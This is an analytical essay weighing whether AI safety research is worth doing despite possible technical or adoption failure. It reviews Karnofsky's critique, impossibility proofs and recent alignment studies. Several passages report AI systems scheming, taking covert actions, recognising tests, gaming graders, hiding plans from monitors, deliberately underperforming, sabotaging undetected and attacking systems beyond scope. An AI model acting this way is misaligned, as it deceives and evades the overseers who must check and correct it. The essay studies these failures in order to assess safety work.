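# Is AI safety research worth doing if it may fail both technically and politically?

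## The objection and its first full statement

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers study how a system can learn what people value, how to keep its behaviour reliable in situations that nobody tested, and how to make its workings understandable to the people in charge of it. Some of this work matters for products already on sale, but the case for treating it as urgent rests mostly on future systems so powerful that one bad mistake could cause a global catastrophe.

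AI safety research can fail technically or politically. It fails technically if nobody finds a method for keeping the relevant systems safe in time. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for the grant-making organisation he then ran, gives an example for non-technical readers. A reinforcement learning system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most "reward", a number it receives from its surroundings. For DeepMind's Atari-playing program, this number was the game score. A far more capable system working outside a game could alter the sensor that reports the reward to always show the maximum, then keep people from shutting the system down or changing it back. This would formally solve the problem the programmers set, but it is almost certainly not what they wanted. The flaw might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough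 and had enough access to the real world, so the system could look safe in every earlier test. The research will have failed technically if such systems go into use before researchers have a design without this flaw.

Adoption failure means that a working method exists, but those who build or govern AI do not use it, or use it badly. Suppose researchers solve the sensor problem, but the solution adds six months of checks to each new system. A company that believes a rival is three months behind may skip the checks. Karnofsky warned more generally that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems may not take enough precautions.

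Critics object that AI safety research is poorly motivated because it may fail technically, and may fail socially or politically even if it succeeds technically. In this report, T is the chance that researchers find a working method in time, and A is the chance that developers and governments use it, given that it works.

Someone who raises this objection could be making any of three claims. The mildest is that the work will probably fail. Many efforts that will probably fail are still worthwhile, such as searching for a missing child when the searchers expect to find nobody. A stronger claim is that the work makes no difference. The marginal effect of the work is the change in the chance of a good outcome that additional work causes. The critic holds that this effect is zero, perhaps because nobody will use the results or because they will not apply to the future that develops. The strongest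 claim is that the work does harm, so its marginal effect is negative.

High stakes can make up for a low chance of success, but they cannot justify work that has no effect, since zero times any value is zero. They also make harmful work worse. A defender who tells every critic that the stakes are enormous has therefore answered only the critic who says the work will probably fail.

"Poorly motivated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the work lacks good reasons, or that the people who do it are biased because they enjoy the puzzles, have friends who believe in the cause, or depend on it for their salaries. People's motives don't determine whether they are right, so evidence of bias is a reason to recheck the arguments with more suspicion, but it can't replace checking them.

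### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He published a long post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. The post contains all three claims and includes numbers on two of its points.

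He first set out the institute's case as he understood it. Someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within perhaps 20 to 100 years. It will probably act to maximise some measure of value, its utility function, and humans will be unable to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of possible values, so unless its builders take great care, the AGI will be "Unfriendly" and will in effect wipe out humanity. The world therefore needs a "Friendliness theory", which the institute could use to build a safe AGI itself or pass on to others building an AGI.

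Karnofsky's first objection assumes that the institute has built the AGI, has a formal argument that its utility function is Friendly, believes the argument is airtight, and has had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it. The institute then switches the machine on and leaves it to reshape the world. Karnofsky still put the chance of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring at over 90%. He borrowed part of his reasoning from Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum where the post appeared, who compared the task to cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades proving their schemes secure, and they still find that a proof was wrong or that the formal definition of "secure" missed something. Karnofsky added that the programmers' values might themselves be catastrophic in some way nobody foresaw, or that the values might be fine but the machine's model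 of the world faulty. His objection rested on a general conviction that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. It applies only if people relying on a theory launch, without any experiment, a machine that nobody can afterwards correct, so it is not an estimate of the chance that safety research as a whole will fail. He distinguished an "agent", which carries out the action it has scored highest, from a "tool" such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one but does not drive the car. He expected an AGI in tool form to be both possible and much safer, and thought people could even use it to work out how to build a safe agent, testing as they went. He argued that the institute was doing harm, because steering attention toward agents made matters more dangerous.

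Some of the institute's supporters had answered him by saying that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. His reply is an early statement of adoption failure. A programmer who releases an agent to gain power is already ignoring the conventional wisdom that one does not hand control to a computer before being very sure of it. He saw no reason why that programmer would stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, which would almost certainly slow the project down greatly, just as ordinary caution and testing would. He thought the proper remedy was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents.

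Karnofsky did not quantify this doubt, which applies to a programmer who has already chosen speed over caution. It also depends on an assumption about what later writers call the alignment tax, or safety cost, meaning the money, speed or performance a developer gives up by using a safety method. If the method is slow and expensive, his inference is strong. But even a reckless project might adopt a method that required giving up almost none of these.

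The second figure concerns the claim that the work makes no difference. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He saw several ways this could happen. Specialised AI might improve so much before AGI arrived that people could prepare far better than anyone could in 2012, which would make the earlier theory useless. Or the distinction might disappear in practice. As far as he could tell, the engineers behind Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could measure its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so being intelligent and doing what people wanted were the same thing. He had been making a version of this point for a year. In an exchange between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, who took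 the institute's side, wished for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to misbehave. He granted that their value was hard to assess because no one knew how long it would be before they were needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

Unlike the estimate about a launch, the estimate of irrelevance covers every future Karnofsky could imagine, including those in which nobody builds a Friendly AI or any AGI at all. Multiplying the two remaining probabilities, each under 10%, would not show that the research had less than a 1% chance of doing good, because the launch estimate describes what happens after one particular reckless act, and good research might help by persuading people not to commit it.

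He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would raise it. He rejected the reply that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He also complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements, offered few tests by which anyone could hold it to account, had unearned confidence in its own rationality, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009 out of a budget of $541,080. His remarks on overconfidence come close to the charge of bias. But he was criticising only one institute and its one approach. He called reducing extinction risks a promising cause for philanthropy and planned to look into it further.

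### The replies

Before the post appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. By September 2012, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had both published replies.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that a hundred of the best minds would miss something fatal. He argued that human values are complicated, but that their complexity is finite and people can study it. He also thought Karnofsky had misread the purpose of the proofs. Nobody at the institute believed that a proof would guarantee safety. In their view, a self-modifying AI might work if there was a proof that it would keep its goals stable, and doom was certain without one. He wrote that he would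 feel fairly relaxed about the outcome given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses. His reply is a fair challenge to the confidence of the 90% figure, but it concedes part of Karnofsky's point, because in Karnofsky's scenario the first wrong guess carries the full penalty.

Yudkowsky replied that describing a tool in plain English hides the difficulty of building one. A machine that "just shows you a plan" has to model its user, predict what the user will understand, and choose among possible explanations by some criterion, and each of those steps can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers, with great confidence, that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would require the same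 specialists as building a safe agent. He added that plenty of existing software, such as high-frequency trading programs, already acts without asking anybody.

Muehlhauser then turned to Karnofsky's first figure. He argued that if tools are not an easy solution, the objection shows only that Friendliness theory can at best reduce the risk, which the institute had said all along. The logic is sound, and a high failure rate by itself settles little about whether the theory is worth developing. If, hypothetically, a launch fails 99% of the time without the theory and 92% of the time with it, Karnofsky's estimate is right, but the theory still raises the chance of survival from 1% to 8%.

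Muehlhauser answered the charge of irrelevance by saying that the institute wanted a team of experts on the whole problem, whose job would include judging which research was likely to stay useful. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that people can do things now to improve the odds. This case did not depend on a sudden leap to AGI. Karnofsky accepted that a broader mission weakened some of his criticisms, but he thought it also left donors with less to check and so raised the standard the organisation had to meet.

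Karnofsky's doubt about racing programmers held up best. Muehlhauser himself argued against relying on tools because six careful teams might build only tools, and a seventh might then build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky did not expect a team like the seventh to adopt a safety theory. Muehlhauser recognised the problem by listing coordination among developers as a research subject, but he did not show that the research would reach the people who most needed it.

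### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI far more seriously. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. He gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky's biggest change of mind concerned an assumption behind his 2012 post. He had thought that any topic so important must have its experts, and that if computer scientists did not endorse the institute's views, they must have strong arguments against them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that many had not thought about the matter or were afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made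 much the same case as the institute had, but more carefully. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading figure in the field, agreed that aligning machines with human values was a problem, and the published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. None that he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers did not have the strong counterarguments he had assumed.

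Karnofsky was also influenced by rapid advances in deep learning and reinforcement learning. In those frameworks, an agent looked easier to build than a tool, and the transparency he had counted on looked very hard to achieve. In the 2016 essay, he also gave up the claim that early work would almost surely be irrelevant. He now saw at least a 10% chance that someone would develop "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In that case, the methods of 2016 might still matter. He had also come across concrete technical problems, including the reward sensor problem, that seemed worth solving however long transformative AI took.

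Much of the original objection survived. His largest reservation was still tractability, meaning how much progress additional effort would produce, and he wrote that the work could easily be futile. He also thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, for instance by provoking premature regulation. He did not replace his two 90% estimates with new numbers. But he had dropped his confident prediction that the work would be irrelevant, and he was no longer confident that tools offered a way round the problem. Given the stakes and how few people were working on them, that was enough for him to make the cause a priority. The reversal is good evidence that his inference from the silence of experts was poor. It is very weak evidence that safety research works, and he did not present it as such.

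He also considered whether he was biased. He wondered if he had rejected the institute to keep his distance from low-status people. It did not feel that way to him, though he knew of no good way to check. He also wondered if he had changed his mind because of his new friends. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with strong ties to the community that had long promoted the cause, and he judged the change in his social circle a real but minor factor. In the essay he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Accusations of bias do little to settle the question, partly because they can be made against both sceptics and converts.

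### What his organisation funded

Open Philanthropy's programme outline, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, covers technical research on accidents as well as strategic and policy work, so it addresses both technical and political failure. Its programme officer, Daniel Dewey (2017), similarly distinguished in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* between the risk that systems do not reliably do what people want and the risks in how influential actors respond to those systems.

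One of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants went to MIRI, the institute Karnofsky had refused to recommend. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors and eight outside academics review recent results that MIRI considered among its best, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda behind them. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. For this agenda, something close to the 2012 judgement of irrelevance still stood.

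Open Philanthropy nonetheless gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. The grant-makers distrusted their own assessment because few people were qualified to make one. Another reason was that Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They also wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches, and they credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and at length. But their doubts led them to reject a larger grant they had considered, of $1.5 million a year for two years.

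According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Open Philanthropy had by then given about $7.5 million to AI safety, including $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. Its funding for MIRI still grew. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy now operates as Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky left it in April 2024.

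### The questions to answer

Karnofsky thought in 2012 that the work would probably come to nothing, and in 2016 that it easily might, and he drew opposite conclusions about funding the cause. The chance of failure alone cannot decide the matter. Anyone who wants to judge the objection has to answer seven questions, in roughly this order:

1. How likely are researchers to find a method that works in time?
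2. If they find one, how likely are developers and governments to use it, and to use it properly?
3. What chance of success do those two answers give together, and how much does added work change it?
4. Is that change worth its cost given what is at stake, or can a chance be too small to act on?
5. What should people do if nobody can estimate these chances with good reason?
6. Could the research make a bad outcome more likely?
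7. Would the same money and talent do more good in policy work, or in an effort to halt the most dangerous development?

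## Judging the chance that safety methods will work

Critics give three technical reasons for thinking that T, the chance that researchers find a working method in time, is low. Some argue that mathematics rules out any guarantee of safety. Others say that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing what kind of machine it will be. A third group accepts that a method might work but doubts that anyone could tell whether it had. Experiments on capable models now provide evidence relevant to all three arguments, though much more about present systems than about the far stronger ones that make the work seem urgent.

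### Impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has devoted much of his research to the limits on monitoring, explaining and predicting advanced AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, he introduced the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe, in theory or at least in practice. He and Mario Brcic have also collected impossibility results, proofs that no general method can establish certain facts about an arbitrary AI system. Several such arguments rest on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953.

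Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, such as never outputting instructions for making nerve gas, rather than how its code is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no checking program can correctly answer, for every program, whether that program has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

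In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI. Let M be a model that turns an input i into an output M(i). Let J be a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The model is aligned if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i. Writing J would mean expressing in code what people want, but Melo and colleagues assume J already exists. They ask only whether there could be a verifier V that reads the code of any model and reports whether it is aligned.

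To show that V cannot exist, they describe a model that would defeat it. This model contains a copy of V and can obtain its own code, which is a standard programming trick. On one particular input, it runs V on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output that J rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only outputs that J accepts. V is wrong about this model in both cases, so no verifier can be right about every model.

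*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any formal system rich enough to reason about AGI has some true statements that can't be proved within it. So an AI could be safe even though nobody could prove it safe within that system.

Real computers have finite memory, so someone could in principle check a model on every possible input, but in practice this would take far too long. An input of ten characters, at eight bits each, allows 2^80 possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 38 million years. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence cites a proof that checking an alignment property over all the inputs of even a simple type of neural network is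 NP-hard. This means, roughly, that with every known method, the work grows unmanageably in the worst cases as the problem gets larger.

All of these results concern arbitrary programs or worst cases. The proof uses a model built to defeat its examiner, and an engineer who wants a safe system doesn't have to build one like it. A program that prints the number 7 and stops is easy to verify, despite Rice's theorem. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), which discusses MIRI's research, says that a theory good enough to predict *every* advanced AI system, however it was built, would be far more ambitious than one good enough to build *at least one* system that its makers understand. (Issa Rice is not the Rice of the theorem.) The impossibility results rule out the first kind of theory but not the second.

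Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own proof. They recommend building AI from parts and operations already proved safe, so that the design provides the guarantee. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its training doesn't ensure that the estimate lies between 0 and 1. If the designers pass the estimate through a function whose output always lies in that range, they can guarantee the range without examining the network. A more general design runs J on each output before release and substitutes a harmless stock answer whenever J rejects it. The combined system then satisfies J on every input, whatever the model does.

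The filter can judge an output only if the model finishes producing it, and an AI agent working in a loop might never stop. Melo and colleagues would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. A filter that checks one output at a time could still pass a series of harmless-looking steps that are harmful together. The larger difficulty is writing J. A rule that keeps a number between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody has written one that recognises every harmful plan.

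In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety*, Yampolskiy argued that anyone who could predict all the actions of a more intelligent agent would have to be that agent. He added that testers can spend weeks or months on a large language model and still miss some of its abilities because they do not know what to look for. But safety does not require predicting every action. Even though nobody can predict the next move of a chess program that beats all humans, the move is certain to be legal if the surrounding software accepts only legal moves. This works because the rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal, whereas no such rules define which actions in the world are harmful.

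Großmann thinks this missing list is a deeper problem than the computational one. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Whether an action is harmless can also depend on facts that nobody has yet. He imagines an AI helping a drug company improve how two proteins bind, and a new pathogen later turning out to rely on a closely related interaction. One proposed answer is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. His argument is a serious objection to aligning AI with human values in general. It has less force against the narrower aim of preventing a catastrophe, because even people with very different values mostly agree that an AI should not disable its own off switch or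 seize a power station.

Großmann's title goes further than his argument. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that the worst-case results do not show that every system is hard to verify. But he denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended use, and his denial is convincing for neural networks as companies now train them. It leaves almost no chance of proving such systems safe, but T is the chance of a method that works. Engineers rely on many things that nobody has proved safe, because they can test them.

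### Airbags before cars

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman told an interviewer that it was futile to study the safety of AGI seriously without understanding AGI. He did not object to raising awareness or exploring possibilities, but he compared proposing specific mechanisms to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

The comparison is good because an airbag's design depends so much on the details of the car. The designer has to know how fast cars travel, where the driver sits and what the driver's head would hit in a crash. Someone who had never seen a car could work out that fast vehicles would be dangerous, but would probably design the wrong protection.

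Some of the early research did suffer in this way. Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted that MIRI's agenda would help with deep learning, which companies used to build the leading systems of the following decade. The problem of teaching values to a machine changed too. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method at the time was trial and error in simulated environments, and it was unclear how a program that learned by playing millions of games against itself would learn what people care about. Part of this problem became much easier when companies began training models on vast quantities of human writing, from which the models picked up a good deal about human values.

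Defenders of early work have answered Littman in several ways. In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) point to the large number of publications on AI safety. This is a weak reply, since publications show that people can do the research but not that it will help. Their stronger reply is that AI is already in use, so developers can work on safety and capability together. Yampolskiy had earlier argued that safety mechanisms might take longer to develop than the AI they are meant for, in which case it would be a mistake to wait just because that AI is decades away.

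The arrival of capable models has mostly settled the matter for systems like them. Littman's objection no longer applies to language models, because they are already in use. Researchers can take a real system, deliberately produce a failure in it, try a remedy and measure the result. They call these deliberately flawed systems "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use.

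His objection still has some force against work on machines far more capable than any person, because nobody has built one. Its strength depends on how developers build them. If they gradually improve existing systems, today's methods have a fair chance of working on the new ones, or at least of failing in instructive ways. If the strongest systems work on quite different principles, some current research will look the way MIRI's 2016 agenda looked to its reviewers. Waiting for those systems to appear is also risky, because there might then be very little time left for safety work.

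### Why a good test result can mislead

Karnofsky later described a different obstacle in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He wishes safety research were like crash-testing cars, but gives four reasons why a test of an AI system may not be as informative. A crash test gives engineers a good indication of what would happen on the road, and if they miss something, the usual result is a handful of accidents, a recall and a better design.

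Karnofsky names one difficulty in measuring AI safety after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while other cyclists failed drug tests. Investigators later found that he had doped throughout his career and hidden it skillfully. Suppose developers change a model's training and then see fewer deceptive answers. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at working out when they would catch it. Karnofsky notes that the last outcome has some value if auditors can check real-world use often enough to catch most deception.

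A system might also behave well only while people hold power over it. King Lear's two elder daughters professed their love while he was dividing his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. Volkswagen programmed engines to control their emissions fully only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators can test a car on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take control of the world.

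His other two reasons concern systems that researchers don't yet have. When he wrote the essay, AI systems weren't capable enough to show much of the deception and manipulation that worried him, so he compared studying them to studying human medicine with only laboratory mice. He expected this problem to pass, but feared that companies would by then be rushing to copy and deploy the more capable systems. His last reason was that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability might fail on AI far beyond it. Such systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. He compared preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

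These arguments limit how much a passed test should reassure anyone, though they don't show that safety methods fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to be concealing a dangerous tendency, and that a safe model would pass the test 99% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to about 52% if a concealing model would pass 90% of the time, but to about 91% if a concealing model would pass only 10% of the time. The value of a safety test therefore depends largely on how hard it is for a concealing model to pass.

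Karnofsky saw some hope in interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, because these are probably harder for a system to disguise than its behaviour. He also mentioned supervision by other AI systems and randomised audits that put extra effort into catching deception. Such a technique helps only if it lowers the chance that a deceptive model goes undetected, which is easiest to establish while models are still weak enough for people to catch them by other means.

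### What safety training has achieved

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They defined scheming as secretly pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend, and used "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a measurable proxy. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of principles against covert action before acting. In more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

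This is a large effect, and it appeared in situations the training had not covered. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be undergoing a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests. Researchers could now investigate Karnofsky's worry about Armstrong, but they had not removed it. The remaining rate of 0.4% also matters, because it would mean 4,000 covert actions in every million such situations if real use resembled the tests. Real use may provoke misconduct much less often than tests designed to do so, but even a low rate could produce many covert actions in a widely used system.

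Other researchers have asked whether AI can do some of the safety research itself. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported in *A3* that an automated agent could reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions). Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which gave automated researchers ten failures to work on, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks, power seeking, invented facts and breaches of privacy.

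For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor then inspected the code and rejected methods for problems such as using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results and try again.

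The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (best possible score − score before).

A model that rose from 40% to 70% on a test with a maximum of 100% would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean falls to zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test, so the agents could not succeed by focusing on one test and ignoring the others. The scorer also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

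The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further trials kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. These results are much better evidence than high scores on the original tests, because a method that had only taught the model to pass those tests would probably have done worse elsewhere.

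Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the group submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

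The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and had no chance to improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which exaggerates their performance because the scores were noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the human mark was easy to beat. The study is poor evidence that agents have better research judgement than people, but good evidence that they can search through many possible methods cheaply. The agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

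Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some built training data to imitate a test or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. However, the count covers only cheating that the monitors detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

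Chen and colleagues limit the claim in their title to "well-characterized" failures. Their version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this qualification. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because researchers could already define and measure every failure in the study. The models in the main experiments were also small, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive heavy further training on other tasks. Two of the three researchers work for Anthropic, which made the agents, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

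One smaller experiment comes closer to the situation that matters most, in which people use the AI they have to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one, with around 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on a measure of alignment covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data, and two points is a very small step in capability. The experiment suggests that a slightly weaker model can help to align a slightly stronger one. Nobody knows whether this would keep working over a long series of such steps,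 or whether errors would build up.

### Whether people can still see the failures

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it has become one of the main ways to catch misconduct, because a model's plan to break a rule often appears there. Apollo Research and OpenAI relied on it to find out whether their models had recognised a test.

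OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this source of evidence had weakened. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the new model, GPT-6 Astra, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it. The more detailed document released with the model, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning.

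These results illustrate Karnofsky's problem. Fewer flags may mean better behaviour, but to the extent that flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, they may also mean that less of the bad behaviour is visible. Some evidence supports the more favourable interpretation, since the evasion occurred mostly in tests where people had told the model to evade, and OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways of checking alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought. Astra's better scores are some evidence that its training worked, but they would be stronger evidence if its reasoning were more readable.

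A safety method that works today can stop working if developers change the design it depends on. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same layers of the network, so that more of the computation can take place without appearing as text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned in ways that people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

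Other research has also found weaknesses in monitoring. Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it. He also cites a study in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests during such evaluations, which suggests that familiarity with tests can make a model appear safer than it is. During tests in July 2026, AI agents attacked real external systems, and some continued even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope.

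That episode is evidence that developers have not solved alignment for current models. It also shows that some failures still leave readable traces. Investigators can study these traces and developers can train against them, but learning from failures would be harder if there were fewer.

### From present systems to stronger ones

Some researchers have concluded that alignment is easier than they feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough, partly because models absorb human values from text and partly because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, since new models need enormous capital and progress has been smooth. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's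 Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

Neither man's view translates directly into a value for T. Dalrymple's figure also depends on what companies and governments do with the methods they have. Good news about alignment can weaken the case for more research, because if existing methods are enough, T is high but additional work may barely change it. Garriga-Alonso resigned for that reason, which is almost the opposite of the usual complaint that the work is hopeless.

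Their optimism depends heavily on repeated attempts. Garriga-Alonso in effect claims that developers have something close to the penalty-free guesses that Yudkowsky wanted in 2012. This has been true so far, but it would stop being true with the first system that could prevent people from correcting it. Yudkowsky still fears that there is too little time for trial and error before AGI. The record of gradual improvement is good evidence that the next model will resemble the last one, but weaker evidence about a system that can outwit its supervisors, because no previous model has tested that case.

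Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, takes a position in between. He titled one post *Alignment is not solved, but is increasingly looking solvable*. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes instead to solve the "much easier" problem of building a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and more trustworthy at it. That model would then work on aligning its successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the established term "scalable oversight" for research on aligning models smarter than the people responsible for them.

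The August study supports part of this plan by showing that agents can already improve safety training when they can test whether they have succeeded. But Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because such tests existed, and they name scalable oversight as a task that lacks them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research becomes dangerous where such tests are missing, because people have to judge the results themselves and may overlook errors. An agent might produce a convincing but mistaken argument that a new system is safe, without intending to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues add that even measurable progress may slow down. Their agents could try a method in half an hour, while some failures of stronger systems might appear only over days of independent work. Safety research could then fall behind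 capabilities research, which gets faster feedback.

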